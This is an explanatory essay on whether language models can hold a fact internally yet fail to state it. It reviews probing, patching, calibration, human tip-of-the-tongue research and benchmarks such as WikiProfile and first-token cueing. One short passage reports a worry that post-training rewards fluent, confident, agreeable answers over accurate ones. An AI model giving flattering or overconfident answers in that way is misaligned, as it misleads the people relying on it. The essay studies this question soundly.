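# Whether a language model's knowing an answer can be separated from its fluency in saying it

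## What it means to know an answer and to say it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. During training, a model learns many facts, which it stores in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When a user asks a factual question and the model cannot look anything up (researchers call this closed-book question answering), the answer has to come from those weights. The answer is often wrong, and a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one.

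*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) begins by asking which well-known band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis, but suppose a model says the Smiths. Its weights may not connect Oasis with the Boardwalk, because the fact hardly appeared in the training text or the model was too small to retain it. Or the connection may be there, but this question did not bring it out. The second explanation is plausible because a model can sometimes say where Oasis played their first gig and still fail to name the band when the question starts from the club. Researchers call this pattern the reversal curse.

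In the title, an empty shelf is a fact that the model lacks, and a lost key is a fact that it holds but cannot reach. A bigger model or more training text can supply a missing fact, while later training or more computation when the model answers can improve access to a fact it already holds. An accuracy score counts either failure as one error. A *recall failure* is an error on a fact that the model holds, according to some stated test.

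If a model can hold an answer and fail to say it, as in a recall failure, knowing and saying might depend on different mechanisms inside the model. They might also be a single process that researchers measure at two points, with something going wrong in between.

### Four things "the model knows" can mean

One experiment shows how broadly the everyday word "knows" can be used. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. They sampled 1,000 answers from the model and scored the candidates in several ways.

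A model has a *held answer* if a stated test shows that the answer is in its weights or internal states, whether or not the model says it. The test here was a small classifier, trained on other questions to recognize correct answers from the model's internal state after it had read a question and a candidate answer. The classifier gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", 0.465 and no wrong answer more than 0.065. By this test Gemma holds the answer, because the classifier ranked it above the wrong ones, although 0.465 is still below even odds.

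*Verbal fluency* is how readily the model produces a well-formed answer, and researchers usually measure it by the probability the model gives to the answer's words. By this measure, the ranking reverses. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries.

*Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model uses to say how likely its answer is to be right. Gekhman and colleagues got poor results when they asked for numbers, so they used a related measure. They showed the model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability the model gave to the word "True". "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both scored 0.980.

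The remaining sense is the *knowledge signal*, internal activity that marks a question as one the model can or cannot answer, without being the answer itself. For example, some activity might rise whenever a question names something familiar. It might rise for "B58" before the model has settled on any company, and it would rise just as much in a reader of car magazines who has never seen the bus. This signal is easy to confuse with a held answer, as Gekhman and colleagues warn. A classifier can do well at sorting true statements from false ones by detecting the model's uncertainty, and recognising that "BMW" is wrong does not give the model the answer "Volvo Buses".

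### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; "Volvo Buses" might be the three tokens "Vol", "vo" and " Buses". It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of models, describes two parts to each layer. An attention block moves information from one token position to another. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately, and researchers often think of it as a kind of memory for facts.

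Both blocks read from and add to the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position. Leaving out some rescaling, the update is a plain sum:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

At the token "B58", for instance, one layer might add something that amounts to "bus", and a later layer might add "made in Sweden". Because the outputs of the model's parts are added together, a researcher can ask what each part contributed.

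After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The *logit margin* is the difference between the logits of two candidate outputs. If "BMW" has a logit of 5 and "Volvo" a logit of 3, the margin is 2, which makes "BMW" about 7.4 times as probable as "Volvo" (e² ≈ 7.4).

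*Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes out about one time in five. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Either way, the model appends the token and runs again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the answer has probability 0.2.

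When probability is used to measure fluency, longer answers tend to score lower just for being longer. The raw product of Gemma's token probabilities for "BMW Group" was 0.001, but it rose to 0.114 once Gekhman and colleagues adjusted for length. The first token also matters a great deal, because everything after it has to fit. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured how spread out the probabilities were at each step of an answer in Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that the spread was widest at the first token and fell sharply after it.

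Researchers use three main tools to examine a model's internal states. One is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from those states, like the one that ranked the bus makers. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to a model's internal states to see how the output changes. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual way to compute the vector, which is to take the difference between the model's internal states under two contrasting conditions. For example, one could subtract the average state on questions about invented people from the average on questions about famous people, add the result while the model processes a new question, and see whether the model becomes more likely to answer.

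*Patching* copies internal states from one run into another to find which of them carry an effect. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle:

1. The researcher scrambles the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
2. The researcher copies one state, from one layer and one position, out of an undisturbed run and into the scrambled one.
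3. The amount of probability that "Seattle" regains measures how much that state mattered.

The states that mattered most were feed-forward outputs at the words "Space Needle" in early layers and attention outputs at the final token in later layers. Both are steps in the same computation, so this result does not yet show that knowing an answer and saying it are separate mechanisms.

*AUROC* is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Volvo question, the candidates included two acceptable answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of an acceptable and a wrong answer. Token probability ranked the acceptable answer higher in three of the eight, or 0.375, which is worse than guessing. The probe ranked it higher in all eight. Gekhman and colleagues define a similar measure for a single question, while AUROC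 usually pools many. Sok and colleagues used the uncertainty at the opening token to predict whether answers were correct, and got AUROCs between about 0.6 and 0.85 across 16 models on English questions.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. If only 60 of those 100 answers were right, the gap would be 0.20. If the model also gave 100 answers at 60% confidence and exactly 60 were right, that gap would be zero and the ECE would be 0.10. A good AUROC does not guarantee good calibration. A model that assigns 91% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but it is badly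 calibrated if half its answers are wrong.

### The same gap in people

Psychologists encountered this problem about sixty years ago. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, that tested whether people's sense of knowing something they can't recall is accurate. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) describes the procedure. People tried to answer general-information questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For the ones they missed, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer. Then they took a multiple-choice test, where the options for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

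Hart found the predictions fairly accurate. Dozens of studies followed, and according to Nelson and colleagues, they usually found accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. In their own experiment with 32 students, the rank correlation between the feeling of knowing and later recognition was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The correlation falls short of 1 partly because a person can choose Jupiter by luck or by ruling out the other three answers.

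A year after Hart's study, *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon*, by Brown and McNeill, examined the more vivid feeling that a word is about to come to mind. They read definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students and asked anyone who had this feeling to write down whatever they could about the missing word. The students had the feeling 360 times, and in 233 of those cases the researchers could identify the word the student was looking for. Students guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. When the word was "sampan", the guesses included "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong".

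Later work has made it less certain that Brown and McNeill's students were reading off parts of a word they held in memory. Cleary and Schwartz (2025) point out in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* that Brown and McNeill never collected guesses from students who were not in a tip-of-the-tongue state, so they had nothing to compare the 57% with. Cleary and Schwartz also report a 2023 study by Huebert and colleagues that made this comparison. It found that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state offered more fragments, but any given fragment was no more likely to be right.

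Hart proposed that the feeling of knowing comes from a monitor with direct access to memory, which checks whether an answer is stored before the search begins. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued that there is no such monitor. In this account, a person tries to retrieve the answer, and the feeling of knowing reflects how many pieces of information come to mind and how easily, regardless of whether they are correct.

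*Illusions of Knowing* (Koriat, 1998) describes an earlier experiment in which people studied a nonsense string such as BKRN, did something else for a while, wrote down the letters they could remember, and rated their chance of recognising the string. The ratings rose with the number of correct letters and also with the number of wrong ones, even though wrong letters made recognition less likely. The ratings still predicted recognition fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55, because about 90% of the letters people wrote down were correct. The total number of letters, right or wrong, predicted recognition about as well, with a correlation of 0.58.

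*Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) extends Koriat's account to general-knowledge questions. A rival view, which Koriat attributes to Reder among others, ties the feeling of knowing to the familiarity of the question, since people can judge whether they know an answer faster than they can produce it. Both theories predict that the feeling will usually be right, so the evidence that separates them comes from cases where the wrong material comes to mind, and it favours Koriat.

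Hart's monitor would be a separate mechanism, whereas Koriat's feeling of knowing is a by-product of the attempt to answer and depends partly on ease of retrieval, which is close to fluency. But Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, treats the tip-of-the-tongue state as a real split between being convinced that one knows a name and being able to produce it, so an inferred feeling can fail to match performance.

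Confidence in an answer already given seems to differ from a feeling of knowing. *Metacognitive domain specificity in feeling-of-knowing but not retrospective confidence* tested 100 people on general knowledge and on newly learned material. People whose confidence in their answers tracked their accuracy well on one task tended to show the same pattern on the other. The study found no evidence of such a link for feelings of knowing.

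All of this applies to language models only by analogy. Sok and colleagues use the tip-of-the-tongue experiment as motivation but do not claim a shared mechanism, and Calderon and colleagues are just as careful. Cleary and Schwartz define the tip-of-the-tongue state by the feeling that accompanies a failure to recall, whereas tests on models measure only the failure.

### Why accuracy is not enough

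In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 100 questions, and a researcher also tests whether it knows each answer. The right answer counts as "said" if the model outputs it.

| | Right answer said | Right answer not said | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Held** | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| **Not held** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is 60%. Of the 40 questions in the middle column, 26 are recall failures and 14 are missing facts. These 40 can include *abstentions*, where the model says "I don't know", as well as wrong answers, however well or badly worded. The 6 are lucky or educated guesses. Sok and colleagues give the example of a person who is told only that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" and might well say Paris.

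Suppose another model also has 54 and 6 in the left-hand column, but has 2 recall failures and 38 missing facts. Its accuracy is also 60%. If each model recalled every fact it held, the original would reach 86% and this one only 62%. Both of those figures depend on how we test whether a model holds a fact. A more lenient test would move questions from the bottom row to the top without any change in the model.

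## The argument that knowing and saying use different mechanisms

A gap between what a model holds and what it says doesn't show that two mechanisms are at work. The argument that there are two starts from four premises:

1. Recognising a right answer and generating one are different computations.
2. A model can register that a subject is familiar before it retrieves any fact about it.
3. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and each token it writes constrains the next.
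4. Post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, rewards the model's answers and does not directly supervise its internal states.

The conclusion is that knowing and saying depend on at least partly different mechanisms, so either could fail while the other works.

Ordinary language models generate text token by token, and most post-training rewards the answer. It is an empirical question whether recognition and generation differ inside the model, whether familiarity comes first, and whether training on answers makes those answers diverge from the model's internal states.

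### How well the premises hold up

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare generating and judging an answer with recall and recognition in human memory. To generate an answer, a model has to retrieve a fact from its weights. To judge an answer it has already written, it can assess how well the whole answer fits the question. The two tasks clearly have different inputs, but it is less clear that they use different mechanisms, since the same layers and weights run both times.

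Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal state into many simpler components, few of them active at once. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The components that best separated the two groups appeared at the last token of the name, from around layer 9 of 26. Attention heads in later layers move facts about the subject to the end of the question.

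This shows that the model registers familiarity before the facts reach the place where it needs them. It doesn't quite show that familiarity comes before retrieval, because early feed-forward blocks may already be assembling facts at the name itself, as they did for the Space Needle. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the order of events as models answer questions such as which continent Kenya is in. In a small Qwen model, they separated the part of the internal state that reflects the country named in the question from the part that reflects the continent. Changing the country part began to alter the continent part while the continent part was still forming, so the stages overlapped. In a Llama model, they found no sustained period with this kind of effect.

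An internal signal that a name is unfamiliar also doesn't automatically make a model abstain. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used internal states from before the answer to tell real names from fabricated ones in every model family tested. Only one of the models, Gemma-4-12B, spontaneously declined to answer.

Because a language model generates one token at a time, it can output an answer that is less probable than another, even without separate mechanisms for knowing and saying. Suppose a model gives the single-token answer "Boston" a probability of 0.35 and the token "New" 0.40. After "New", it gives "York" 0.5, "Orleans" 0.3 and "Haven" 0.2. Greedy decoding picks "New" and then "York", although "New York" has a total probability of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for "Boston".

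Experimental support for the premise about post-training is mixed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) described the worry that human raters reward fluent, confident, agreeable answers without seeing the model's internal states. They then tested a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to every item in a logic test even though a probe could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. If post-training had caused this bias, the base model, which had not gone through that stage, should not have shown it. But the base model also answered YES nearly every time, and a larger base model showed almost no such bias.

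Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. They patched internal states from true statements into false ones and mapped where this pushed the model's verdict towards "TRUE". Across seven datasets, the maps for the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher. The direction that marks statements as true also barely changed, while the direction for refusing harmful requests changed a lot. These results fit the idea that post-training mostly alters how a model responds, although refusing a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance. However, states copied from the post-trained model into the base model often failed to work there, so post-training had also built some new representations of facts, even though it rewarded only the model's answers.

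### First-order and second-order confidence

Research on how people judge their own decisions offers a more exact version of the argument. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider someone who watches moving dots and must say whether they are drifting left or right. The dots produce internal evidence, X_act, that is positive if it favours right and negative if it favours left. The person answers "right" whenever X_act is above zero. Confidence is the probability that this choice was correct, given the evidence the person has.

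In a *first-order* account, confidence is read directly from the evidence that determined the choice. Suppose the evidence averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with noise of standard deviation 1. If X_act is 0.3, the person says "right", and Bayes' rule gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65. Weaker evidence lowers confidence towards 0.5 but never below it, because the person would have said "left" if the evidence had favoured left. The person can therefore be unsure, but can't detect an error in Fleming and Daw's sense, which means concluding that the other answer was better.

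In a *second-order* account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation with its own evidence, X_conf, which is correlated with X_act but can disagree with it. It is like judging a colleague's answer when you have also seen the dots. You hear the colleague say "right" and estimate how likely that is to be correct. If you strongly favor left, your confidence in the colleague's answer drops below 0.5. The answer itself also counts as evidence. In one simulation, confidence was about 0.7 even with X_conf at zero, because a fairly reliable decider had chosen that answer. If X_act and X_conf are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the account becomes equivalent to the first-order one and can no longer explain error detection.

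This is why researchers treat error detection as a sign of second-order evaluation. But Fleming and Daw also describe a *post-decisional* model, in which evidence keeps coming in after the choice. If the person who said "right" at 0.3 then receives a further reading of −1, the combined evidence gives that answer only about a 0.20 chance of being correct. The person has detected the error by continuing the same task, without a separate evaluator.

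For a language model, the first-order signal would be the probability of the answer's tokens. With thousands of possible answers instead of two, that probability could be as low as 0.1, so a first-order model could rate its own answer as probably wrong. It would rate another answer higher only if choosing one token at a time had missed the most likely answer, as with "Boston".

Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered, stated its confidence, and later saw its answer again and judged whether it was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, the model's stated confidence predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.737), but token probabilities did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.481).

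A pure readout of verbal fluency can't explain those numbers. The post-decisional model can explain why Gemma catches errors at all, but if new evidence were simply added to the old, token probabilities should have kept some predictive value among the wrong answers. I think this is only weak evidence against the model, because token probabilities also depend on wording and are a poor measure of the original evidence.

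### The case for a single process

A language model computes every output from its internal states, so the states should contain more than the output shows. Villuri and colleagues spell this out for a YES/NO question. The logit margin between YES and NO, m, is a single weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal state, h, and the answer depends only on whether m is above zero:

h → m → answer

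Each arrow can lose information about the right answer but can't add any. In Gemma 3 27B, h contains 5,376 numbers, while the answer is one of two words. For the answer to reflect what h contains, the weights have to pick out the relevant information and zero has to be a suitable threshold for the margins. Villuri and colleagues write that "concealment is generic", and in their experiment a badly placed threshold accounted for most of the gap. Losing information this way doesn't show that knowing and saying use different mechanisms. A thermostat might measure temperature to a tenth of a degree and still only switch the heating on or off.

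Defining "knows" is also difficult. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, from Oliver's Notes, treats "the model knows X" as shorthand for a claim that some stated method can read X from the model's internal states. But a classifier as capable as the model itself could work out the answer from any state that preserved the question, so it would find "knowledge" almost everywhere.

Even simple probes can mislead. The logic probe that Villuri and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.962, but a version trained without the premises still reached 0.817. Much of the probe's success therefore came from how plausible the conclusions sounded.

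Whether a model "says" an answer also depends on how it is measured, since greedy decoding, 1,000 samples and a multiple-choice test can give three different results for the same model. I don't think this objection makes the question meaningless, but anyone who reports a gap between knowing and saying has to name both measurements and show that the gap isn't just due to one measurement being better than the other.

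The main experimental support for a single process comes from *SCIURus*, by Teplica, Liu and colleagues (NAACL 2025). They tested eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets that mostly test factual recall. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the model's last layer at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe's output, called P(IK) for "probability that I know", is a knowledge signal. If the same parts of the model produce both the answer and this signal, interfering with those parts should affect both.

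The researchers tested this in three ways:

- **Patching.** They blanked out the subject of a question and restored one internal state at a time. If a restoration brought the probability of the right answer halfway back to normal, P(IK) should also come halfway back. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases (R² > 0.6), and it beat chance in 403 of 414.
- **Removing one layer at a time.** They switched off single attention or feed-forward layers and used the change in P(IK) to predict the loss of accuracy. The prediction beat chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median R² was only 0.33. In six combinations R² was negative, which means that guessing the average would have worked better.
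- **Removing random sets of layers.** They switched off each layer with a probability of one in five, over 2,000 trials, and estimated how much each layer contributed to accuracy and to P(IK). The contributions matched better than chance in all but one combination, with R² between 0.06 and 0.53.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that the parts involved were "largely, albeit not entirely, the same". The patching result makes it hard to believe that the knowledge signal comes from a self-contained module elsewhere in the network. The layer removals are less persuasive, because switching off an early or late layer can leave a model unable to write coherent language, which could disturb both measures even if they relied on different mechanisms.

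The patching test also excluded the cases that matter most here. It left out questions where the model gave the right answer's first token a probability of 0.05 or less, which would include many recall failures. P(IK) also comes before the answer, while a second-order evaluation comes after it. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that the probe direction for P(IK) was almost perpendicular to the one for whether the model would accept its own answer (cosine similarity 0.007). Knowing that it can answer a question and noticing that its answer is wrong may well be separate abilities in a model, even if the first shares most of its mechanisms with recall.

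### What would count as separation

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 questions. The researcher counts how many right answers it recognises in a list and how many it produces unaided, then makes two different changes to its internal states. The numbers here are invented:

| | Recognised | Produced |
|---|---:|---:|
| **No change** | 80 | 60 |
| **Change A** | 79 | 35 |
| **Change B** | 55 | 59 |

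Change A alone gives a *single dissociation*, in which one ability is impaired and the other is spared. This shows that the two tests measure different things, but not that they rely on different mechanisms, because producing an answer may just be harder. A weak trace of a fact might be enough to pick it out of a list but not to write it down, in which case any general damage would impair production first. For the same reason, finding that a model holds answers it never says doesn't show that the mechanisms are different.

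Adding change B gives a *double dissociation*. Difficulty can no longer explain the pattern, because change B impairs the easier task but not the harder one. Fleming and Daw cite something similar in people. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex can still discriminate between visual stimuli well above chance, but can't tell when they are right. In fast laboratory tasks, by contrast, people often notice an error almost as soon as they make it.

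Finding some questions where a model knows without saying and others where it says without knowing is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because two noisy measurements of a single quantity will sometimes disagree in both directions. Gemma rejected 2% of its own right answers, which could be real cases of saying without knowing or could be noise.

Probes can't settle the question either. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained separate probes for whether a maths problem is solvable and for whether the model says it is, and found that the probes used different directions. But probes don't show whether the model itself uses those directions. Evidence that knowing and saying use the same layers doesn't prove that they share a mechanism, because different computations can run through the same layers.

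The most direct evidence is an intervention that changes one ability but not the other, because the researcher causes the split rather than looking for one that already exists. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that interfering at the position that produces the answer's first token did not change the model's stated confidence. To be convincing, an intervention must have more effect than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size, which is why Wei and colleagues compared each of their changes with eight random ones of equal length. The test of the unaffected ability must also be hard enough to reveal damage, since scores on a recognition test that is far too easy would stay near 100% after almost any damage.

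A model can keep an ability after losing a state that supports it, because another state carries some of the same information. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the state just after Gemma's answer with an average one, the model detected its errors as well as before. When they did the same to the answer's last token, error detection got much worse, and in some of the middle layers it got worse still when they replaced both. The two positions carried some of the same information, so the first result alone would have made the state after the answer look irrelevant.

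## Behavioural tests of answers held but not said, and said but not held

Outside researchers can't look inside GPT-5 or Gemini 3, so their evidence of a gap between knowing and saying has to come from the models' replies to questions. The usual method is to ask for the same fact in several ways and see whether the model gives it in response to some but not others.

### Ten questions about one fact

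Calderon and colleagues built a test set called WikiProfile, which has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test whether a model holds the fact, which the paper calls "encoding" it. In one, the model gets the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. In the other, the same passage ends with a question asking for the name. The passages are typically about 100 words long. Models learn facts by continuing text like this, so they should be able to produce a stored fact most easily here.

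Another four questions omit the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, with one of each pair in Wikipedia's wording and the other in more casual wording. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answers every question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The grade for a question q leaves out refusals and vague replies, which were rare:

g(q) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

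A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two passage questions. It *knows* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four free-answer questions without the passage.

The condition for storing a fact is deliberately easier to meet than the condition for knowing it. Calderon and colleagues reason that producing a fact once, in any setting, shows that the model stores it, while real knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. But these definitions create some of the gap between storing and knowing. Suppose a model passes one of the passage questions and then answers the other four questions correctly 8, 7, 6 and 4 times out of eight. The last score is exactly 0.5, so the model doesn't "know" the fact, even though it gave the right answer 25 times out of 32.

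The researchers tested 13 models, with and without "thinking", which means letting the model write out intermediate text before it answers. These are the results for four of them, as percentages of facts:

| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known either way | Not encoded, not known | Not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
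| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| **GPT-5** | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| **Gemma 3 1B** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite encoding them. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but Calderon and colleagues' later summary gives 26–34%, which matches the detailed results.) In the Gemma family, the bigger model has far fewer facts it doesn't encode and far more recall failures.

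The strict definition of knowing doesn't account for the whole gap. If we count only the questions that ask for the bassist, not the band, GPT-5 still misses 17% of the facts it encodes.

A more serious worry is that the passage helps too much. A hundred words about a Glasgow band might let a model work out an answer that it doesn't store. The researchers tried to remove guessable facts, and "Bobby Paterson" would be hard to guess from a description of his bandmates. But the worry matters for one of their main results, about rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble reaching them, but the results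 would look much the same if the passage were helping the model to guess.

### Questions asked backwards

The Wikipedia article names the band before the bassist, so the model probably learned the fact in that order. The reversal curse should therefore appear when a question names the bassist and asks for the band.

In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves. GPT-5 got 82.9% of its encoded facts right on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones.

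This disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice. Nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. If a model had learned the link between Paterson and the band in one direction only, it should struggle with the reverse question in either format. Calderon and colleagues therefore see the reversal curse as a failure to recall an answer that the models can still recognise.

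However, a model can more easily get an answer right without knowing it when it only has to recognise the answer than when it has to recall it. The options for the Love and Money question were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions Friends Again as the musicians' former band, so a model that has never heard of Paterson can rule that one out. The researchers chose wrong options of the same type and theme as the right answer, but the wrong bands may still have been less plausible than the wrong bassists, which would make the reverse questions easier.

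They did check for another possible bias. The passage questions ask for the bassist, so looking only at encoded facts could favour the direct questions. When they included all the facts, the models still had more trouble with reverse questions in free answering, and the gap in multiple choice was still much smaller or absent.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking helps models recall facts they encode much more than facts they don't. GPT-5 failed to directly recall 33.7% of the facts despite encoding them, and thinking recovered 64% of these (21.5 points). Thinking recovered 17% (0.8 points) of the 4.8% that GPT-5 neither encoded nor knew without thinking. Among models trained to think before answering, the recovery rate was 40–65% for encoded facts. For facts that were not encoded, the paper gives 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The wider range is better, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini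 are both above 15%.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

1. Thinking makes the answers more varied, so one of them is more likely to be right by luck.
2. The model works the answer out from other facts. It might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club.
3. Thinking helps the model reach a fact that it already stores.

The models trained to think became more consistent, which counts against the first explanation, because luck can't make a model consistently right. That explanation fits rather well for the Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step. With reasoning, these models were more likely to get the right answer at least once in eight tries, but less likely to get it nearly every time.

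The second explanation is harder to rule out. These facts don't need several steps of reasoning, and thinking helped mostly with the encoded ones. Both points suggest that thinking helps the model recall facts rather than work them out. But a model that doesn't encode a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out. The comparison group is small too, because Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 of the facts.

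Even if thinking improves recall, it may not involve a different mechanism. The text a model writes while thinking becomes part of what it reads next, so it could serve the same purpose as the Wikipedia passage by giving the same mechanism a better prompt.

### A hint of one token

Sok and colleagues gave models a much smaller hint than a Wikipedia passage. Their method, First-Token Cueing, writes the first token of the right answer into the model's reply and lets the model continue.

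Suppose a researcher asks a model which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and it answers "London". The researcher asks again, but starts the model's reply with "P". If the model continues with "aris", the cue has corrected the error. The main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the entire answer.

Llama 3.1 8B got 4,628 of 12,253 English questions wrong without a cue. The cue corrected 46% of these errors, or about 2,140, but it also made about 420 of the 7,625 correct answers wrong. Across 16 open models, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the cue corrected did not change much.

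However, a model could guess Paris from the clue "P" without holding the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable", and they ran several checks to find out how many are real recall failures.

Some of the checks show only that the content of the cue matters. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and the most probable wrong first token lowered it in both Llama models on which it was tested. Neither result settles the question, because a right first token would raise accuracy and a wrong one would lower it even if the model were guessing.

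A better check is to count how many answers in the dataset share the same first token. If the cue works by giving the answer away, it should help most when only one answer starts that way. The researchers compared cueing with an imaginary perfect chooser, which tries each of the model's likely first tokens and takes a right answer if one turns up. On questions where the right first token was not among these, cueing beat the chooser by about 8 percentage points when the cue fitted only one answer, and by 10 to 16 points when it fitted 2 to 20. Cues that fitted 21 or more answers gave almost no advantage, so a cue still has to carry some information to be useful.

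### The crossed-cue control

The most careful check tests each question with both a right and a wrong first letter for the answer. For example, one question might ask which city hosted the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another which city hosted the 1908 Olympics (London). The model answers each question once starting with "P" and once starting with "L". Each letter is right for one question and wrong for the other, so any general effect of the letter cancels out.

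Each real pair had answers of the same type, such as two places or two people. The analysis covered questions where the right start was not among the model's likely choices and its probability was within a factor of about 2.7 of the wrong start's. If the cue were only a hint, the model should continue equally readily from either start.

Sok and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one continuation. Suppose the model splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two continuations after "P", and evenly after "L". The entropy is about 0.33 after "P" and 0.69 after "L", so the model continues more confidently from "P".

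In the four models tested, the right start led to the more confident continuation on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore had some information about the right answer beyond its type and the original probability of its first token.

That effect is real but modest. Suppose a model always favours the right start when it holds the answer and otherwise favours it half the time. A score of 67% would mean that it holds the answer to about a third of these questions, since 0.33 + 0.67/2 is about 0.67. A score of 60% would mean a fifth. These rough figures apply only to questions where the model gave the right start a low probability. The case for recall is stronger when the right first token was the model's second to fifth choice, because the cue then fixed about two-thirds of the errors.

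The researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could find a good start for itself by making it begin an answer with each of 36 letters and digits. For 64% of the questions, at least one of the 36 answers was right, but using the model's own probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. On questions where the model had originally begun with the wrong character, its continuation was usually more confident from the right character than from a typical alternative, but more confident than from its original character only 40% of the time.

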